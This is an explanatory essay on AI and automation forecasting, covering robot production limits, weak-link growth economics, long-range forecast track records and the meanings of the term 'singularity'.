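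Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but wrote on 22 November that people were updating too quickly. Tadepalli accepts that the findings bear on how soon AI will automate AI research, but they don't show how soon the resulting systems would match top experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that nobody has yet collected. Someone who already doubted that automating AI research would soon lead to such expertise has no reason to change their mind just because Anthropic's research got faster.

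## How long from automated research to the automation of all work?

Once AI could do its own research, it would still lack expertise in other fields, and it might also be unable to do physical work such as unblocking a drain. Automating physical work would require robots that are as good with their hands as people and cheaper to employ, factories to build them in, and electricity to run them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lists tasks that seem likely to stay with people for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport.

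These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons. Rewiring takes dexterity, which better robots could supply. A robot nurse might be capable years before regulators license it or patients trust it, which would delay the use of robot nurses but not full automation as the surveys define it. Football fans pay to watch people play, and better machines wouldn't change that, so some work may stay human permanently.

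### How fast can factories build robots?

Damon Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This seems right if the robot's body is good enough, since people can already operate robots remotely. The lag between cognitive and physical automation would then depend largely on how fast factories could build robots.

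Robot production starts from a low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates the world's robot output in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
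| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from so few robots that the trend is hard to trust. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because today's models can't do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027 and demand for them was almost unlimited. The closest precedents come from wars. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year once it began. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. But even with massive government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

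New factories would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are reducers, precision gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take twenty times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now, and about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

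Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small share of them at first. The following table shows how long it would take to build a billion robots, starting from that rate at the end of 2030.

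| Doubling time of production | Years to build a billion | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as for humanoids recently | 3.6 | 2034 |
| 1 year | 6.1 | 2037 |
| 3 years, the average for all robot types | 13.8 | 2044 |
| 8 years, as for robotic arms | 26 | 2057 |

The calculation ignores robots wearing out and the possibility that a robot working nights might replace more than one person. If capable robots arrive later than 2027, all these dates will be later too. Electricity would be a smaller obstacle. If each robot used half a kilowatt around the clock (an invented figure), a billion of them would need about a seventh of the electricity the world generates today. Supplying that much would take a lot of construction, but it wouldn't obviously stop robot production.

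### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière deliberately left out robots that help build more robots, and AI that manages the expansion better than people could. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought put both at the centre of *The industrial explosion*, which describes three stages of growth. AI would first direct human workers, perhaps by talking them through unfamiliar jobs, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work, and fully automated factories could build complete copies of themselves about once a year with present physical technology. Later, nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale, might shorten the doubling time much further. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, and the limits natural resources would set, in Forethought's *When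 will AI transform the physical world?*

Binder reached a similar figure by a different method. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity that go into making machines, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (July 2026) reports his estimate that the economy could double about once a year even under heavy regulation, compared with every 23 years now.

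A cruder calculation shows that this isn't absurd. Jones and Tonetti assume that an economy's stock of buildings and equipment is worth about two and a half years of its output. If robots did all the work and all output went into expanding that stock, it would double in 1.7 years (2.5 × 0.69, ignoring wear). Running the same machines day and night could cut that to a year. But if only a fifth of output went into expansion, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling would take almost nine years. So the speed depends on how much people choose to consume as well as on engineering.

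A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder remarked that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Other readers thought the estimates were too slow. David Manheim, in a comment quoted under *The industrial explosion*, suspected that Davidson and Hadshar had assumed workers' productivity follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times more productive than the average, AI that brings everyone closer to their level would raise productivity more than the estimate allows. Another reader objected to treating the doubling times of living things as a limit for robots, since a cheetah's top speed doesn't limit how fast a machine can move.

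### Why the last one per cent matters

All these doubling times assume that people don't slow anything down. Suppose a process takes 100 days and AI makes 90 of them instantaneous. The other ten days remain, so the process runs at most 10 times faster. If AI eliminates 99 days, the limit is 100 times. In general, when a share *p* of the time disappears, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). A drug that needs six years of trials in patients and four years of other work would therefore still take at least six years, however quickly AI did the other work.

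Economists apply the same idea to the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), whose model Jones and Tonetti extend, treated AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. They found that bottlenecks could limit growth, but that growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones calls the tasks that hold up the others "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. He also points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

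To put a number on this, suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but between tasks rather than between researchers and compute. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula matches the 100-day example. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which shortages limit output more.

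| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour, about a third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of costs | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

At their preferred value of σ, infinite productivity in all the mental work people now do would raise GDP by less than a fifth, but at σ = 0.75 it would more than triple GDP. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth therefore depends on σ, which most forecasts don't mention. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) similarly attributes the divide mainly to how seriously each side takes weak links.

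Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, with AI helping to find the ideas that make further automation possible. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, growth is indistinguishable under full and incomplete automation for the next 75 years, so people couldn't tell from economic statistics which was coming.

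Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they describe as heroic. The computer-industry simulation also begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) nonetheless finds Jones's reasons for expecting modest medium-term growth strong, and stresses that they are compatible with very rapid progress in AI. By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects general-purpose AI to automate the long tail of remaining tasks sooner than Jones does. This is a fair criticism of calibrating the model to the past, when engineers usually had to design a separate machine for each job.

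Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, conceded much of the economists' case in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He wrote that the weakest part of his argument was its need for full automation rather than 99% automation. AI might design experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. He also suspected that researchers surveyed about machines doing "every task" may have in mind slightly less capable machines, which would have much smaller effects.

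Karnofsky replied that a few industries might be enough. If AI fully automated the production of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, these industries could supply each other and grow explosively while the rest of the economy lagged behind. This answers part of the objection well, because a shortage of kindergarten teachers doesn't hold up a solar panel factory. Measured GDP might grow slowly while the number of robots doubled every year, because people would be spending most of their money on services from other people. But the 99% problem also applies within this smaller group of industries. Robots would have to do every repair and find a substitute for every scarce part, and someone would have to grant the mining permits. Karnofsky acknowledged that he hadn't worked out in detail how AI could do all this.

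### A model that joins compute to growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects compute-based forecasts to this kind of economics. Once a model is trained, the remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the tasks it can do, and harder tasks need much more compute per worker. The extra output pays for more chips and research, which let AI do more tasks, as in Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. A forecaster who assumes a fixed date for automation misses this feedback because the date depends on how much money early automation brings in.

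Users can change the main assumptions on a website. The date of full automation depends largely on how much compute it requires, as it did in Cotra's report, and that amount is no better known here. Higher returns to research on chips and software speed up the loop, while adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand industry quickly, slow it down. The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much the unautomated ones hold back growth.

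The model also needs an assumption about what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Suppose digital workers are unlimited on 90% of tasks and σ is 0.3. If the displaced people can't change jobs, the economy's effective supply of labour rises 2.7-fold. If they all move to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people do each of those, and the supply rises 27-fold. Output would rise by less, because buildings and land wouldn't increase as much. *GATE* assumes free movement by default, describes this as relatively aggressive, and offers no movement as an extremely conservative alternative. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some accountants could retrain as electricians within a few years and others never would.

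*GATE* can't be used to estimate how long physical automation would lag behind cognitive automation, because it doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks. It places all tasks on one scale of difficulty, and enough compute automates any of them. A user could represent robots by raising the compute requirement, but more compute doesn't produce more of the reducers that robots need. The standard version also assumes a planner who invests for everyone's benefit and foresees the results, so it probably understates real delays. Optional settings let users add uncertainty and underinvestment in research.

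### Decades or years?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread like electricity and other general-purpose technologies. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan wrote in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

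In their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They don't think self-improving AI would change this, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it. People can also be slow to adopt tools they already have. Almost a year after OpenAI first released its reasoning models, hardly any ChatGPT users were using them, until GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically.

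That last example can also support the opposite conclusion, since one change to the product removed the delay. The normal-technology view is most convincing where a new system has to fit into old institutions, as in hospitals or aviation, and less so where a company can start afresh with AI workers or build an automated factory in a country that welcomes it. Fast growth there would put pressure on slower places to follow, and Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. Reports of faster AI research, such as METR's on Anthropic, don't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about what happens outside the laboratory.

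Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects long delays for different reasons. In April 2025 he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. In an earlier dialogue, *AI Timelines*, he had given a longer median of 40 years for automating 99% of remote jobs, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

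Erdil used the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a measure of AI's economic importance. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do from home. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, so he expected a slowdown.

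So far the slowdown hasn't come. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. Its annualised revenue had risen by almost $200 billion in a year, while the straight line implied a rise of $80 billion. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, as Erdil's exponential forecast implied. This growth counts against his reason for expecting a slowdown, though not decisively, because companies buy chips in the hope of future profits. Erdil notes that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold.

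Erdil's other main argument concerns the cost of AI labour. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step tasks such as online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves to work that evolution has made people good at, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. AI might then need about as much computing power as the brains it replaces, and he thinks the world could afford that much in around 20 years.

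He also expects broad automation to come before any great acceleration, because AI progress needs chips and data from a fast-growing economy as well as clever researchers. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for American growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, 10 to 15 years after his median for remote work. People with shorter timelines reply that his model leaves out AI that thinks much faster and better than any human. Such systems might design simpler robots, get more out of existing factories and learn more from each experiment, which would remove many physical obstacles within years. Some delays, such as waiting for concrete to set, would remain, but nobody knows how much of today's delay is unavoidable and how much comes from slow decisions and poor design.

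Erdil is nevertheless certain that full automation will eventually come. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that societies can delay a very useful technology but can't forgo it. (They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this conclusion.) They point out that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, and they expect the same advantage to let machines outcompete people in virtually every job. Their historical evidence includes the many inventions that several people made independently and governments' failure to suppress the printing press and strong encryption. They accept that human cloning is an exception so far, but think it offers too little immediate advantage to be a good test.

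The argument is strong for work where customers care only about the result, and weaker for work such as football or childcare, where some customers want a human to do it. Competition may push every country towards automation, but the argument doesn't establish how quickly, and it is compatible with a billion robots in 2034 or in 2057.

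## How well have long-range and AI forecasts done?

Forecasts of full automation cover decades, and hardly anyone has properly checked forecasts that long. The best evidence comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to predict events up to 25 years ahead, and the last deadline passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Accuracy fell as people forecast further ahead, at a rate that depended on the subject.

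### Predictions that came due after 25 years

The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of forty possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

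| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Base-rate score | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

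The base-rate score is what someone would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that actually changed. This score is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that share in advance.

Scores get worse with distance partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder. Comparing scores with the base rate allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score was a third of the base-rate score at ten years and half of it at 25, so they still did much better than the base rate. On borders, the ratio rose from about two-thirds to almost nine-tenths. At 25 years, the forecasters did hardly better than someone who knew only how often borders change, and specialists had no advantage over non-specialists.

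The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. The scores show that some 25-year forecasts can be useful, but they are poor evidence of how well people can forecast a technology that changes every few months.

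Rare events also make forecasting records hard to interpret. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster would foresee an unprecedented event such as human-level AI.

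Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, covers shorter periods. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, an online discussion, reproduces some of its unpublished results. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as if they had guessed at random. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

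One participant objects that such results depend on which questions the organisers ask. Anyone can predict that the Sun will exist in ten years, but nobody can predict a coin toss. Another points out that some questions get easier without anyone getting better at prediction. If the question is whether a large earthquake will strike by next October, little time remains for one to strike by September. The results still have some value, but both objections make it risky to apply a rate of decline from one subject to another.

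### Scoring the futurists

There are plenty of older technology forecasts, but most are hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

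Precise forecasts can be hard to grade too. A 1980 forecast had world population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was just over 6 billion. The forecast was about 4% too high, and a grader has to decide whether that is close enough. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. Without a baseline, someone who predicts only obvious things can look highly skilled.

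Estimates of Ray Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on the grading. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave his predictions for 2009 much lower marks, and those for 2019 even lower ones. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022).

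Not all the graders scored the same predictions, and they applied different rules. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. The software existed by then, but most people still typed. A grader who asks whether the technology worked will score this prediction higher than one who asks whether people dictated most text.

The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke have had a similar reception. Holden Karnofsky based the verdict in his title, *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022), on a project that scored their predictions and Robert Heinlein's. Luu thought the scoring was too generous. Even a fair score would be hard to apply to other people, because these writers are famous partly for the predictions that came true.

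### When the size of the error is predictable

Forecasts of technology costs are easier to check, because there are yearly figures and it is clear when a price has fallen. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated in advance how large the errors in such forecasts should be.

They work with the logarithm of a technology's cost, which changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. This is called a random walk with drift. As in Roodman's model of world output, each shock has a lasting effect. Let *K* be the typical size of a shock, and suppose the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly

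*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, so if a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the trend is a larger source of expected error than the shocks. METR's time-horizon record is about seven years long. If it behaved like a technology cost, the two terms would be equal for a forecast about seven years ahead.

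Solar panels provide a worked example. In 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The logarithm of the price had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with shocks of about 0.15, over 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the formula gives

0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58.

The square root is 0.76, so a typical error is a factor of 2.1 in either direction. Past errors were larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for these runs raises 0.76 to 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. The following table uses the corrected formula.

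| Year | Years ahead | Middle forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.00 |
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.26 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.13 |

The middle forecast for 2030 is less than a fifth of the 2013 price, but there is still about a 5% chance that the price will be higher than in 2013.

By the end of 2025, modules cost about $0.09 per watt, according to Human Progress, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 money. The formula gives a middle forecast of $0.25 for that year and a range of $0.05 to $1.23. Prices therefore fell much faster than the trend, but stayed inside the range. (The two price series may not be exactly comparable.)

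One success proves little when the forecast range is this wide. Farmer and Lafond's own test provides better evidence. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies as if from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five most recent yearly changes each time. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, at about the rate the theory predicts. In the longest forecasts, real progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

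They had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. The method therefore works for technologies already known to be getting cheaper. Nuclear power and solar cells were both new in the 1950s, and nobody could have used the formula then to predict which would become cheap.

The method also assumes that the process stays the same, with a constant trend and shocks of the usual size. Some of the 53 technologies did have breaks in their trends, and the forecasts still held up on average. But the formula doesn't account for larger breaks, such as the fall in family size that ruined von Foerster's population forecast. If AI took over the research that makes solar panels cheaper, the old trend could be far too slow and the error range far too narrow.

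Wright's law predicts costs from the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds it only slightly more accurate than a simple time trend. The two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People often joke that AI has been twenty years away ever since. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested that claim against 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012).

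More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, and current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

The joke has some truth in it, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that ten-year window. It also doesn't fit the AI Impacts surveys, in which the time left until researchers' 50% date for human-level AI shrank by 27 years between 2016 and the end of 2024. That time would have stayed constant if AI were always the same number of years away, and would have shrunk by eight or nine years if researchers had stuck to their 2016 date.

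Someone who said "twenty years" every year for decades could still be reasonable. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%. The chance that it arrives within the next twenty years is then always 50%, however long people have already waited. There is a one in eight chance (0.5³) that it takes sixty years or longer. A long run of failures is therefore some evidence, though not overwhelming evidence, against such a forecast. We also can't use the joke to predict when AI will arrive, because a forecaster with this view would still be saying "twenty years" the day before it did.

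### Misses in both directions

More results are available for AI forecasts that look months ahead than for those that look decades ahead. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), he compared them with the actual scores. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the best system reached 67.5%. But they overestimated how well systems would recognise images altered to fool them.

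Expert panels have underestimated AI progress, as the mathematics forecasters did. In one case, the median forecast for a benchmark was 14%, but AI systems reached 33%. Cotra's withdrawn guess about time horizons was also too low.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, at least at first, by predicting progress that was too fast. Its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later said it was "more like 75%". An event that the scenario places in April 2027 would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace and in December 2027 at 75%.

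A miss of about a year is small compared with the decades that separate other AI forecasts. But the forecasters graded their own work, and combining predictions about revenue, benchmark scores and software into one pace requires deciding how much each should count. The results for 2025 are also weaker evidence about the later part of the scenario, where AI speeds up its own development. If that feedback turned out weak, events could fall much further behind, even after a good grade for 2025.

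So no single correction works for all AI forecasts. Perhaps people tend to underestimate test scores, which developers work hard to raise, and overestimate how quickly those scores will change anything outside the laboratory. That would fit the gap between benchmarks and real work, but a handful of wrong forecasts can't establish it.

### Grading a forecast of one event

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be graded yet because their dates haven't passed. Even when a date passes, the result may be only weak evidence about which forecaster has the better model. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI an 8% chance by 2030 and another gives it 30% (both invented). If it hasn't arrived by then, the first had given that outcome a 92% chance and the second 70%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put 57% on the first having the better model and 43% on the second. If it has arrived,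 that person should think the second is almost four times as likely as the first to have the better model.

Having more forecasters doesn't solve this. Tetlock's group could compare forecasts across dozens of countries and borders, only some of which changed. Thousands of AI researchers have predicted when human-level AI will arrive, but there will be at most one arrival date to check their predictions against.

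People may also disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, more than a fifth of AI researchers said that AGI already existed. The surveys' definition of human-level AI is stricter, but someone would still have to show that machines can do *every* task more cheaply than people.

There are few results by which to judge forecasters so far, and changing a forecast often doesn't show that a forecaster is careless. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026 and again that November. Forecasts should change with new evidence, so a date that never moved would be more suspicious.

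Revisions reveal a mistake if people can predict their direction. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to move her date earlier should move it now. The date for human-level AI in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier in all three rounds since the original, which might mean that researchers react too slowly to progress. But if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and one of these moves was only a year.

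The size of a forecaster's swings can also reveal overreaction. If a forecaster handles evidence correctly, the squared changes in their probability, added up until the answer is known, average *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 20%, that average is 0.16. Rising 30 percentage points and falling back adds 0.18 (2 × 0.3²), which already exceeds the average for the whole period. A forecaster who does this on many questions is overreacting to news, though on a single question it could be chance.

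None of these checks can show that the latest date is right. Forecasters can revise quickly, with no predictable pattern in their revisions, and still have a model that leaves out something important. Near-term predictions are a better test. If a forecaster publishes expected time horizons, revenues and research speeds for the coming year, readers can compare dozens of results with the model years before anyone can score its date for human-level AI.

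## Why do some authors call the period after automation unpredictable?

Several authors have claimed that the period after automation is more or less impossible to predict, usually by calling the arrival of superhuman AI a "singularity". If nobody can predict that period at all, a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks would be little help. These claims differ a lot in strength, and the arguments that the details are unpredictable are much stronger than the arguments that the broad outline is.

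### What the authors wrote

The oldest text these authors cite is an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. This is a forecast of enormous change, but it doesn't mention whether that change can be predicted. Von Neumann was a keen forecaster, and Ulam reports that most of his guesses about the politics before the Second World War and the fighting during it were right, though he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

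Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, added the claim that this period would be unpredictable. According to his own list of his essays, his first published piece on the singularity appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the main passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge expected people to create intelligences greater than their own soon, after which "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He thought anyone setting a story more than a century ahead would have to include a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for readers to recognise the world.

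Vernor Vinge explained at length why the period after superhuman intelligence would be unpredictable in a talk at a NASA symposium, published as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. When it arrived, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job was to work out in detail what technology might do, and they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He could describe what might happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived only by analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals.

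Vinge thought the future would become unpredictable because of minds smarter than ours, not because of automation itself. He saw the automation of higher and higher jobs as a sign that the singularity was near. Without smarter minds, he expected only more technical riches than society could absorb. In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, he said the future would be unknowable in some sense because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. So if machines could do every job but never became smarter than people, there would be no singularity in his sense.

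Holden Karnofsky connects the idea more closely to automation, arguing in his *Most Important Century* series (2021) that AI able to automate science and technology could bring a "deeply unfamiliar future" within this century. But he doesn't consider that future unpredictable. He gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, named stagnation, explosion and collapse as the paths growth might take, and thought there was a good chance that very stable civilizations would fill the galaxy for billions of years.

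Other people tend to make the claim stronger when they retell it. The SF Encyclopedia describes the singularity as the point where technology accelerates "off the map" into unpredictable regions. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, summarised Vinge's last stage as a world that has become "utterly unrecognizable". A reader objected that the continents would presumably still be there, and Nielsen conceded that the phrase was too vague.

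Nielsen also estimated the probability of the whole sequence by multiplying the chance of human-level computers within a century, the chance that they would then quickly make themselves far more intelligent, and the chance that this would transform the world. He used 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, for a reasonable sceptic and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, for a reasonable enthusiast. This range is too wide to be a precise forecast, but it shows that people can argue about the chance of a singularity without knowing what comes after it.

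### Three meanings of "singularity"

In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each of them, and an open email discussion followed for two weeks in September, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who complained that people used the word for at least three different things. Tim Tyler reproduces his list in *The Singularity is Nonsense*:

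- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

None of these meanings implies another. Human-level machines might speed up progress enormously just because there were many of them. A superhuman machine might exist for decades before it changed much. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year, although the atmosphere isn't intelligent and isn't speeding up. Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 refers to verticality, so quoting it as the year when forecasting stops working confuses two of the meanings.

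Bostrom also pointed out that the third claim is a strong one, because it means that we can't learn anything about the later period, not just that we know very little about it now. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to build AI one way rather than another, since nobody could know anything about which way would turn out better.

Vinge's own essay doesn't fit the strong claim that the period is unpredictable. He hoped to find a safer path to the singularity, for example by using computers to improve human intelligence, though he ended up unsure whether it would be safer. He also made many predictions about the period after the singularity, including that minds would exchange far more information than speech can carry and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He considered physical extinction one possible fate for humanity.

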